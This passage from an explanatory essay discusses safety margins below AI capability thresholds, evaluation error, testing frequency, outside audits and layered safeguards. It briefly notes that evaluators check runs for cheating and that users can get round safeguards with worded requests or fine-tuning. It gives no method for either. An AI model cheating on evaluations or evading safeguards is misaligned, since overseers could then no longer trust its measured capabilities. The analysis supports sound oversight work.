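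Larger buffers also bring diminishing returns. Under the same bell curve as before, a model that scores just below 16 hours has a 5 in 100 chance of crossing the threshold before the next test. Lowering the warning level by one month's progress reduces this to about 9 in 1,000, a second month to 1 in 1,000 and a third to 9 in 100,000. Each month of buffer gives up roughly the same amount of use, but the first prevents about 40 missed crossings in 1,000 such cases, the second about 8 and the third about 1. Whether the third month is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed crossing would be and whether large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies.

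Some capability thresholds may already include an unstated safety margin. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. A buffer below such a threshold would add a second margin to one that nobody has measured.

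The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm requires, though. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper evaluations, instead of stopping. If reaching 16 hours leads to two weeks of extra tests, a false alarm does little harm and the warning level can be low. The company can wait for the test results before taking more burdensome measures.

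The sizes of the margins also look arbitrary. Raman and colleagues give half of expert level as an example, without deriving it from any estimate of error. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework, whose wording matches Google DeepMind's, at 10 per cent for the frequency of its evaluations. The company referred to a "safety buffer" but did not explain what it was or what determined how often it would test.

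Aircraft engineers could not derive their factor of 1.5 from a theory either, and it has served well. But they could see that aircraft with about that factor were flying safely, which AI developers can't yet do. A stronger defence of publishing a numerical buffer for AI is that anyone can criticise and correct it. No one can check an unwritten buffer even for consistency from one model to the next. Raman and colleagues argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and for leaning towards safety while evidence is scarce.

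Commercial pressure is the hardest of these objections to answer. Anthropic dropped its first buffer within about a year, and each of its reasons was defensible, much as Cooper had sensible grounds for raising the stresses in the Quebec Bridge. A company that keeps its buffer can understate the measurement instead. Koessler and colleagues warn that fixed limits on risk create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and that the uncertainty in these estimates lets a company reach the result it wants with a "veneer of plausibility". A company whose test score is just above a warning level has the same incentive to understate it.

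Gekker and colleagues propose that separate assessors each estimate one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the organism or releasing it, so that no assessor could choose the final answer. Dividing the work doesn't remove a bias that all the assessors share. If five assessors each set their figure 20 per cent too low, the product falls to about a third of its proper value, an error larger than the whole illustrative buffer. Gekker and colleagues add that experts should settle the threshold while designing the evaluation, since disputes at the final assessment do far more damage.

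### What else a developer could pay for

A buffer rules out some useful deployment, so a developer might prefer to spend the same money on reducing the errors. The simplest way is to test more often. Monthly tests reduce the illustrative buffer from 2.5 to 1.8, but no testing frequency can take it below 1.5, because every test contains the same underestimate. The time an evaluation takes limits the frequency before the buffer gets that low. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory these take a day, but runs crash, tasks need repair and people have to check for cheating, so an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

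Outside checks can reduce the error itself. If an independent team brought it down from 1.5 to 1.2, the buffer would fall to 2.0 with no change in the schedule. Outsiders can also find faults that a buffer would not cover. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the survey evidence was weak and that the overall argument did not account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. A larger margin on the survey results would not have fixed that omission.

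But models improve while checks are under way. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. If ability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in that time. A developer that waited for such a review before acting would use up as much of the buffer as the evaluator error in the example. Outside teams therefore help most when they work alongside the developer's own testers from the start.

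A developer might also not want its own test results to determine which models get checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. With ability doubling every four months, a year's lag is a factor of eight in ability. An audit rule based on that definition would cover far more models than the illustrative buffer, and underestimating a model's ability by a factor of 2 would seldom exempt it.

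Safeguards that work even when the evaluation is wrong are to AI what robustness is to a building. Koessler and colleagues list principles from safe design, including redundancy, layered defences, and systems that fail gracefully. For example, a company could filter dangerous requests and monitor accounts for every capable model, whatever its test result, and keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly.

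Suppose such safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts at serious misuse. For a model just below the warning level, they reduce the chance of an unnoticed crossing followed by unblocked misuse from 5 in 100 to at most 5 in 1,000. Adding 1.3 months of progress to the buffer could do the same, so the two are roughly interchangeable for moderate errors. But if the testers have missed a factor of 10, the extra months do almost nothing, while the safeguards still stop nine attempts out of ten. The model of faulty members showed the same pattern for buildings, where extra steel helped against moderate mistakes and other measures were better against large ones.

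The safeguards have to be as good as the calculation assumes. In early 2025, Raman and colleagues judged virtually all of them inadequate or unreliable, because users could get round them with cleverly worded requests or remove them by fine-tuning. They therefore recommended setting some thresholds without regard to safeguards. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The safety of such a model depends on the margin left before release, which Raman and colleagues consider especially necessary in this case.
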